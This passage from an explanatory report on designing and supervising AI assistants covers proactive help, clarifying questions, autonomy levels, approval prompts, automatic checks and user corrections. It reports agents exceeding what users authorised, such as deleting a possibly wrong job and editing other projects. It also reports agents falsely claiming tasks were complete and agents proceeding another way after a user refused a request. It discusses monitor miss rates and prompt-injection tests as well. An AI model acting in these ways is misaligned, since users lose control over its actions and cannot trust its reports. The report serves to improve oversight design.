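| Scheduled action with a cancel window | "Adding this in 60 seconds", with a cancel button | The guess is probably right, and she is at the screen | She doesn't see the notice |
| Adjustable autonomy | A setting to add entries freely but ask before sending | Users or tasks differ in how much freedom suits them | She forgets what she has allowed |

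A suggestion can also complete part of a task. When LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. The user then chose a time herself instead of having to correct a wrong guess.

People use previews when they have them, but previews may not improve the result. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students wrote code with an ordinary chatbot and with an assistant that also offered unrequested suggestions. Those who could preview a suggested change in their own code did so more than twice as often as they copied code by hand. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the assistant raised the share of tests that students' code passed by 12% with previews and 18% without them.

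A cancel window only works if the user sees it. Suppose cancelling takes 5 seconds but she sees only half the notices. An unwanted calendar entry then wastes about 150 seconds of her time on average, and the assistant should act only when p is above 93%, just four percentage points below the threshold without a cancel window.

A system with a cancel window acts unless the user stops it in time. When LookOut asked a question and the user didn't answer, it apologised and disappeared without acting. Teams should follow LookOut's approach for messages to clients, because a user who is away from her desk hasn't agreed to send them. A cancel window is more suitable for calendar entries, which she can delete later.

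### Timing unrequested help

People are most receptive to unrequested help when they have just finished something. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added such help to a programming tool that 15 professional developers used for five days in their normal work. The assistant intervened 229 times, at three kinds of moment:

| When the assistant offered help | Opened the suggestion | Dismissed it |
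|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished piece of work to the project | 52% | Not stated |
| After a request that seemed ambiguous | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 31% | 62% |

Timing may not explain all of these differences, because the assistant offered a review of finished work in the first case and another attempt at the same problem in the last. Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean it was useful, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

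In the laboratory study *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students received 398 unrequested offers of help or changes to their code. They engaged with 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged most after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a code comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Offers made when a student stopped typing worked badly, because students who looked idle were often thinking. Some students selected code to focus on it, and the assistant treated this as a request.

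Unrequested help disrupted students even when they liked it. They rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 with an assistant that only answered requests, and at 4.6 with one that intervened without showing what it was doing. They didn't finish their tasks significantly faster with either assistant.

How often an assistant makes suggestions also affects whether people like it. In *Need Help?*, 80% to 90% of students preferred an assistant that waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions to the ordinary chatbot, but only 47% preferred a version that waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at once. The 5-second version raised the share of tests passed by about 12%, as much as one of the slower versions, so a team that measured only output would have missed that fewer students preferred it.

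Most of this evidence comes from programming, but Horvitz studied email. He found that people waited longer before scheduling a meeting when the message was longer, up to a point, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with longer messages. An email assistant could similarly wait until the user has had time to read a message, and offer to schedule a follow-up just after she sends a reply. Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents respond to requests by default, and cite research by Edwards and colleagues in which people tolerated non-urgent interruptions poorly.

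### What clarifying questions do to checking

In Horvitz's calculation, the only drawback of asking the user a question is the time and attention it takes to answer. A recent experiment suggests that being asked also leads people to check the result less carefully.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or choosing a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed their answers. Everyone received one correct response and two that each broke a requirement stated in the task.

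| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions requested fewer changes based on personal taste, presumably because the response already suited them. But they also accepted more errors. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

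People missed errors more often in the parts of a response that the assistant's questions had covered, accepting 60% of responses with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. In the smart lock task, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one she could install but that would arrive after her deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because the assistant had asked or because the response visibly matched their answer. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

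If an email assistant asks "Morning or afternoon?" and then writes "Friday morning", the user could therefore miss a wrong day that they would otherwise have caught. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the system has checked, and automatically checking the parts it asked about. They haven't tested either idea, but the second is attractive because it doesn't depend on the user's attention.

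### Signs of too many or too few questions

Never asking questions would be worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them, and another in which all ten language models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied programming tasks with simulated users, found that results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

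Teams can look for signs of both problems in their logs. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, checks for several signs of excessive questioning. Interruptions can be a sign that the system asks too few questions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The table lists these signs along with some specific to email.

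| Too many questions | Too few questions |
|---|---|
| The assistant repeats a question or asks for something already in the request. | It invents a missing date or name. |
| Several questions bring little improvement. | Users interrupt to add information. |
| Users nearly always choose the first option. | Users often switch the draft to another thread. |
| Different answers lead to the same draft. | The task is finished but breaks a rule nobody mentioned. |

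The number of questions an assistant asks is, alone, a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) compared methods of training agents to ask questions, and found that methods with similar rates of asking about vague requests could differ substantially in how well the agents judged whether a question was needed. The email assistant's team could test this judgment with 50 requests that need a question and 50 that don't. An assistant that always asks would get the first 50 right and the other 50 wrong.

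The team should repeat the test after changing either the model or the software around it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, how often agents asked for clarification varied more with the surrounding software than with the model.

### Letting users set the level of autonomy

LookOut let users set the two thresholds, but few people know whether they want an assistant to act at 80% or 90% confidence. Named levels are easier to understand. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which were designed for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

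Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level and role | How they work together | In an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. | She writes a reply and asks for a clearer second sentence. |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time. | She writes the part about price, and the agent writes the rest. |
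| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences. | It plans the week's replies and asks how firm to be with Anna. |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent. | It handles the inbox but asks before sending. |
| 5. Observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off. | It answers every email, and she can read the log. |

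Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a weak one can safely work alone on a simple task. Their scheme of autonomy levels is a proposal that has not been tested with users, but it helps a team notice which controls users lose as autonomy increases. At level 3, the user may have to request changes instead of editing the work herself, and at level 5 she can only stop the agent. Both restrictions would conflict with Zhu and colleagues' rule that users should be able to override an agent at any point.

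A product should set the level separately for each task, because mistakes do much more harm in some tasks than in others. The email assistant could file newsletters without asking, add calendar entries but give the user time to cancel them, and request approval for every message to a client. These should be the defaults, and the user should be able to change each one, since people want to give a system different amounts of freedom as they learn what it does well. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

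Level 4 suits messages to clients because the agent can do most of the work while the user keeps the final decision. But Feng and colleagues warn that an approver who is no longer involved in the work may start approving actions without thinking.

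## Supervising an agent: plans, approval prompts and automatic checks

People who have to approve every step an agent takes soon stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. In the largest test so far, an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. People also examine a plan more carefully than a single action. Most of the evidence comes from programming, though. The one experiment on everyday tasks suggests that letting users write their own rules can make supervision worse.

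### Six patterns and what each asks of the user

Suppose a lorry breaks down, and the user asks the email assistant to tell all 40 clients with a Thursday delivery that it will arrive on Friday. The assistant has to find the clients, write the messages and send them. She could supervise it in six ways:

| Pattern | In this task | What she must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The assistant shows the 40 names and the message before it starts. | Whether the plan matches what she meant, and what the assistant may still change |
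| Approval prompt | It asks before each of the 40 messages. | What this one action will do, and whether she can undo it |
| Standing rule | She has told it never to send attachments outside the company. | Which future actions the rule covers |
| Watching and interrupting | She follows a live list of sent messages and can press Stop. | What the assistant is doing now, and what a mistake would look like |
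| Automatic check | A second model examines each message and blocks any that go beyond her request. | What the check looks for, and that it misses some mistakes |
| Review of finished work | She reads a log of everything it sent. | What the assistant did, as well as what it produced |

An approval prompt that shows only a name and a subject line fails the test in the last column, because she can't tell from it whether that client was expecting a delivery on Thursday.

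### Why approval prompts stop working

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of the prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

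Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, perhaps partly because people who click quickly see more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not be enough on its own, because most such commands would still get through.

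Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking "defeats the point of being faster".

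About three quarters of the practitioners looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A prompt should therefore put those facts first. Salerno and colleagues recommend that it also state whether the user can reverse the action. For the email assistant, the prompt could begin "This email goes to someone outside your company. You can't take it back."

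Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that telling users about such incidents will make them read approval prompts.

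These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look is often sensible. Developers may still check code more closely than actions because code review gives them a diff, a list of exactly which lines changed, while an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt to approve an email can do the same by showing the full message and every recipient.

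### How an automatic check works

An automatic check replaces most prompts with a second model that judges actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit the current project freely. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the checking model, which decides whether the user authorised them. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

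In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs on a shared system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is designed to block such deletions because the job might belong to someone else. An email assistant could make the same mistake with "cancel the meeting".

After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user hears about it only if the agent needs her permission or is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

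Anthropic ran this check on the dangerous commands from its experiment. From the published totals, it is possible to work out how the check and the testers overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%). Adding the testers would have raised that to 943 (89.6%). Testers refused only six, or 5%, of the commands that the check missed. If they had refused those as often as the others, they would have caught about 17. Commands that were hard for the check were apparently hard for people too, so a person clicking through every prompt is a poor backup.

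A check's false alarms matter as much as its catches, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its two-step check on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first step, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. A slower second step, which reviewed only the actions the filter had flagged, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

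When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At these rates, the check would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 safe actions, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the job. If the product asked the user about these actions instead of blocking them, she would see about 48 prompts rather than 10,000. She might read them more carefully, but nobody has tested this.

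### How far to believe the Claude Code results

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more closely. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the test and chose the commands. The difference between 14% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

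Anthropic's data from real use also favors the automatic check, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

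Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. It describes the automatic check as "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every action.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he is concerned that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An email assistant is especially vulnerable because anybody can send it text.

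Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test that threat. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. A team can partly follow this approach by not letting an assistant that sorts the inbox send email.

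In late October 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default in most of its Claude apps. The published figures still cover only Claude Code. A check that detects a command to delete a database may be much worse at detecting a price that a client should not see.

### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do, and the user edits, approves or rejects the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* presents this as moving oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want a say.

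Developers' reasons for stepping in support this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened over a risky command. Users can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan because they know what they meant, but they may lack the knowledge to judge a technical command.

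The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones. A user may turn down a good plan because she prefers a different approach. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, extra questions during plan review did not significantly help people find planted errors. Nobody has yet repeated the 1,053-person test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Unforeseen problems can also arise while an agent carries out a plan. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files expenses from a business trip. It plans to read, categorise and submit each receipt, but the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a limit the agent didn't know about. A good agent stops and asks whether to look up the expense policy. One that treats the approved plan as permission to get the claim through somehow could do real damage.

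Salerno and colleagues heard of agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well. When a user approves a plan, the software should therefore limit the agent to what the user approved. If the user approves a message to 40 named clients, the agent should be able to send only that message, and only to those 40 addresses. It should have to ask before contacting any other client it finds.

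Long tasks may need more than one such stop. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the end result. Checking intermediate steps can catch an early mistake before it spoils the work that depends on it. For the delivery messages, the natural place to stop is after the agent finds the clients and before it writes to them.

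### Standing rules that users write themselves

A standing rule lets the user decide in advance how an agent handles a type of action. The usual options are to always allow the action, ask each time or never allow it. Such rules should reduce the number of prompts and keep the user in charge, so they are an obvious remedy for approval fatigue.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied agent supervision outside programming. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

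One group approved every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules on spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model asked about some | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
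| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the prompts still appeared, only later. Participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and they had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group.

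The clearest case is private information, which none of the day's tasks required the assistant to read. Setting the rule to "never" would not have blocked any task, yet only ten of the 35 participants did so. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how they felt about some of the same actions. When they had answered "never" but then set the rule to "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases.

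All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a questionnaire alone would not have distinguished the design that stopped 60% of unrequested actions from the one that stopped 40%.

In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions every time, but people then approved 46% of them. An automatic check that only asks for approval depends on the user's judgment. Blocking all seven actions would have been too strict, though, because most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, even though the user hadn't requested it. It makes sense to block the few actions that would be serious and irreversible, and ask about the others.

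The experiment was short, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. The four categories were broad, which may be why people avoided firm rules, since "Never spend money" would have ruled out the taxi they needed. The difference between rules and approving everything was statistically reliable, but the difference between rules and the model's check was less certain. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the results before that were similar. It remains unclear why people who had written rules approved more.

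Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that a product could detect repeated approvals and propose a matching rule, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. The suggestion and the warning are compatible if the product lists the past messages the rule would have covered and asks the user to confirm it.

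When users write their own approval rules, they tend to make them too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active users had created a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules in practice allowed almost any command. A quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off. Constant prompts had evidently led many people to get rid of them. Claude Code no longer applies the broadest of these rules when the automatic check is on.

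A rule's wording also has to match what the software does. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories, so that one rule could cover many services. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they shouldn't have. A team should therefore attach its most important prohibitions to specific functions, such as the one that sends an email, instead of relying on a model to identify which tools send email.

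Refusing an action can be as ambiguous as a rule. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who turned down several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. An email assistant could offer two buttons, "Not this message" and "Don't contact this client". The second would create a rule for the rest of the task.

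### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, published in February 2026, experienced users let the agent run without approvals about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

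Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest, and argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more corrections. Many interruptions were also unrelated to safety. In 17% of cases, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study measured how often people interrupted, not how many mistakes they caught or missed.

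Watching also becomes impractical as agents work for longer. A typical turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes. An agent may also divide the work among several subagents working in parallel. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said it was impossible to perceive what the subagents were doing.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents include work outside programming, although software still accounted for nearly half of the actions. Human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. People appear to supervise less closely when the work is harder to follow. Agents that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy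 but only 1.7 for risk. High autonomy is reasonable for this task because a missed alert usually does less harm than a wrong message to a client.

A user can interrupt an agent only if it works slowly enough for her to react. An assistant that sends 40 emails in two seconds will finish before she can find the Stop button. If it instead sent five and waited a minute before sending the rest, she would have time to notice that the first messages gave the wrong day and stop the other 35.

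### Reviewing finished work

Checking at the end doesn't interrupt the user, and 52% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents did it. It suits work that nobody else has seen yet, such as drafts or a newly sorted inbox. If the agent has already sent an email, a check at the end is too late to prevent harm, but it may help the user put things right.

Supervising an agent is also hard work. Wu and colleagues found that 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Most said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. A company that introduces agents should allow time for supervision instead of counting all the hours as saved.

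The result alone can be misleading. In the same survey, 41% of developers often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. An email assistant might report that it has told all 40 clients when two of the messages bounced. The user needs the surrounding software to log what was sent and what failed.

Only 20% of the developers kept or audited such a log, though 58% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. But 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. A complete log won't help users catch mistakes if they don't read it, so it should open with the failures and the actions that the user can't reverse, and keep the rest one click away.

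### Combining the patterns for one task

With a separate approval prompt for each of the 40 delivery messages, the user would probably be clicking without reading by the end. The team could combine the other patterns instead:

1. **One plan.** The assistant shows the list of clients, the evidence that each expects a delivery on Thursday, and the full text of the message.
2. **A limit enforced by software.** Her approval covers those recipients and that text only.
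3. **An automatic check.** Before each message goes out, the software compares it with the approved version and blocks any that differ.
4. **A pause after the first few.** She can stop the rest from any device.
5. **A short log.** It lists bounced and blocked messages first.

A single reply to a client needs less supervision. The preview serves as both the plan and the approval prompt, and the user is likely to read it because she has just asked for it. The team should keep the preview even if it adds an automatic check, since Anna may have changed the date by phone and only the user would know.

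Nobody has tested this combination as a whole. The team could do so in a test mailbox by adding to the list a client who has no delivery, then counting how many users notice before they approve the plan.

### What EU law will require

Human oversight will be a legal duty for some products. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with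 the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists human oversight among the obligations affected. According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

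An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applications in a recruiter's inbox probably would. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action, but it does require oversight to be effective. If reviewers approve 97% of recommendations, the company would need better evidence of effective oversight than a record of their clicks. It could get that evidence by planting unfair rejections among the recommendations and measuring how many the recruiters catch.

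## Letting users correct, override and undo

A user who notices a wrong delivery date needs a way to fix it, and the fix has to last. If she changes Thursday to Friday in a draft and the assistant writes Thursday again in its next message, she has to keep watching for the same mistake. Many products offer buttons and settings for correcting the assistant, but some change much less than users expect.

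### What each control has to change

Controls can cover anything from one sentence of a draft to everything the assistant does. Each control works only if the software stores or changes something specific.

| Control | In an email assistant | What the system must store or change |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an output | She closes an unwanted draft. | Which email the draft answered, so that the draft doesn't come back |
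| Edit an output | She changes Thursday to Friday. | The edited text, which must be the version it sends |
| Regenerate part of an output | She asks for a shorter second paragraph. | That paragraph only, with the old version saved |
| Override a recommendation | She marks an "urgent" email as not urgent. | Her decision, which later steps must use instead of the system's |
| Undo an action | She removes a calendar entry the assistant added. | The state before the action, and a way to reverse its effects elsewhere |
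| Return to a checkpoint | She restores the inbox to how it was before the assistant sorted it. | A copy of everything the task can change, saved before it starts |
| Give feedback | She marks a draft as too formal. | Her preference, what it applies to, and a step that uses it in later drafts |
| Change a global setting | She forbids emails to anyone outside the company. | A rule that the software checks before every action, on every device |

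When a user asks a language model to regenerate one paragraph, the model may alter the others too. The software should therefore insert only the new paragraph into the existing draft, so that the user doesn't lose corrections made elsewhere, such as a corrected date.

Undo is often hard to provide because an action can have effects outside the product. If an assistant adds a calendar entry by mistake, deleting it restores the calendar, but a colleague may already have booked a van because of it. Email programs that let people "undo" sending hold the message back for a few seconds. Once the message has gone out, the most an assistant can do is send a correction, so its button should read "Send a correction". An undo button justifies letting the assistant act on less certain guesses only if the button reverses the effects that matter.

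A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. It suits long tasks in which an early mistake spoils later work. If an assistant files 300 emails and starts using the wrong folders after the 100th, returning to the start would discard 100 correct decisions. With a checkpoint every 50 emails, the user can return to the point just after the 100th. She may have moved some emails herself since then, so the product should first list any of her changes that would be lost.

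The scope of feedback is often unclear. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their recommendations, distinguishes feedback on a single item from feedback on a whole class of items. The 21 participants who reported pressing "Not interested" on a post wanted to stop similar posts as well. Someone who deletes "Dear" from a draft may want it gone from this email, from all emails to Anna, or from everything. The assistant could offer those three choices after the edit. If a thumbs-down only sends a report to the developers, the label should make that clear, because the user will otherwise expect the next draft to be different.

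### Do adjustable systems give people control or win their acceptance?

People are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people predict high-school students' rankings on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

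In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts made better forecasts, mostly because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were. A two-point adjustment can't do much to correct a model that is off by 17.5 points.

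Participants' corrections didn't help much. In the third experiment, people who could change the model's forecasts freely did worse in the first round than people who had to accept them. In the second round, participants chose their method. The average error was 17.9 points for those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 points, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Some of these differences may reflect who chose each method. Limiting adjustments did not make people less satisfied.

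Letting users make small adjustments is therefore useful when a system is better than they are and they would otherwise reject it. It could do harm when the system is worse, because it might lead people to accept a bad model. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks. If the email assistant let the user change the greeting but not the date, she might feel happier about sending the draft, but the date would be no more likely to be right. If Anna has phoned to move the delivery, the user must be able to enter any date.

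### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

Overrides corrected errors at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how its staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

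The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those the tool had scored too low, but only around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations into underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised families who needed help.

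Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool flagged as highest-risk, and still 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. When scores were below the highest range, staff showed no clear sign of noticing overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several conditions that probably helped:

- **Independent information.** Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records. The fault had made some of the tool's inputs zero, but the records system still had the correct history.
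- **Practice without the tool.** Staff had learned to interpret the records before the scores existed. People who join later may not have this skill.
- **Authority to disagree.** Staff could reject a recommendation, although in the highest-risk cases they first had to persuade a supervisor.

The tool didn't explain its scores. Showing staff the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged them from opening the original records. The study was based on past staff decisions, so it can't show which condition mattered most. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

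Staff would have needed a way to tell when to override the email assistant, as well as a button for doing it. The assistant should keep the client's messages beside the draft, and a company could have new employees answer some emails on their own before they start using it.

### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

Users can quickly dismiss a recommended video, but the control is effective only if similar videos stop appearing. YouTube told users on its help page that there were "several ways to influence these recommendations" (Fortune, 2022). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested this claim with 22,722 volunteers in 2022.

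As Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains, volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. Mozilla randomly divided them into five groups. In four, the button triggered one of YouTube's own controls, and in the fifth it sent YouTube nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the videos people had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these bad recommendations that each control prevented:

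| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In Mozilla's study of YouTube's user controls, even the most effective control prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" also didn't always block the rejected channel. Videos from that channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to about 0.1%, so roughly a quarter of them remained. A few volunteers may have gone back to the channel, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

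Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for one of the same buttons. They used automated accounts that watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. No control significantly reduced the topic's recommendations in the list beside a video.

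The two studies measured different things. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed one button and did nothing to encourage recommendations on the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and may have kept watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where both studies found the controls less effective. The button can evidently work for a persistent user on the homepage, but ordinary users get much less from it.

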